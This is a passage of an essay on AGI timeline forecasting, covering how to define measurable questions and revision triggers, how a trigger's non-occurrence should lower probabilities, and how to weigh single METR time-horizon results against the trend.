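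The best questions are those on which the models' predictions differ. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey by the AI Digest that helps track whether events resemble an AI 2027-like future. Redwood Research described what progress up to 2027 would have to look like for Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI to be likely. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, and states what evidence would reverse each verdict. It rates three predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to judge.

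Each question must also specify how the result will be measured. "The longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026" could refer to models released by then or to results published by then, and METR sometimes takes months to publish. METR also changed its task suite in January and November 2026, so the record should state which version applies.

### Choosing triggers for a revision

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider their longer timelines if AI completes several-week software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

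Both triggers need sharper definitions. By March 2026, Cotra could point to AI agents that had written a C compiler and a browser, which would have taken people weeks or months. On that evidence, the software trigger had already been met, though these projects were unusually well specified and the results were imperfect. In METR's November measurements, AI still succeeded only half the time on one-week tasks. For the research trigger, "half" might mean half of the tasks or half of the working hours. If AI did every task that takes under an hour, it might do 80% of the tasks but only 30% of the hours.

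A usable version of the software trigger could read: "By the end of 2027, AI systems from two companies each complete at least 10 of 20 unseen software projects that took professionals two to four weeks. The systems receive no human help, and outside reviewers accept the results."

Both of RAND's examples would move a forecast earlier, so a forecaster also needs triggers that would move it later, such as two consecutive half-yearly checks that show no growth in the time horizon, or large cancellations of chip orders. A trigger's failure to occur is also evidence. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2032 is 45%, and a trigger that has a 30% chance of occurring this year would raise it to 60%. If the year passes without the trigger, the probability has to fall to 39%, because otherwise the forecaster would be expecting it to rise on average. Forecasters who revise only when a trigger occurs will miss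 these small reductions and drift towards early dates.

### How strongly to react to one result

METR published its first time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026. On 3 March it corrected a fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons, so anyone who had revised an AGI date in between would have had to revise it again.

A forecaster can avoid much of this by treating a new measurement as one estimate and the trend's prediction as another. Starting from Opus 4.5's five hours and doubling every 4.4 months, the trend predicts 7.4 hours for Opus 4.6, two and a half months later. METR measured 12. If the two estimates are equally uncertain, the best combined figure is their geometric mean, 9.4 hours. Using it brings forecast dates forward by a month and a half, while taking the 12 hours at face value brings them forward by three months. A second strong result, ideally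 from a different developer or a different kind of test, would justify bringing the dates further forward.

Regular reviews also help, and every three months seems reasonable for AI. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if AGI could arrive in the late 2020s, and they recommend following several imperfect indicators rather than any single one.

Some results are too important to leave until the next review. Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast five days after METR published a report on Anthropic with findings their model had not led them to expect. If they are right that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, waiting several months would have used up much of the remaining time. But the evidence came from one company, and METR warned that much of what Anthropic had redacted was open to more than one interpretation. The model-based forecast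 from Lifland's group kept only the simulations with a speed-up close to 1.7 times. METR estimated the overall acceleration at 1.3 to 3 times and guessed that AI accounts for 80% of it, which would put AI's own contribution at about 1.2 to 2.5 times. A quick revision could weight the simulations across that whole range and name the next independent measurement that would confirm or reverse the revision.
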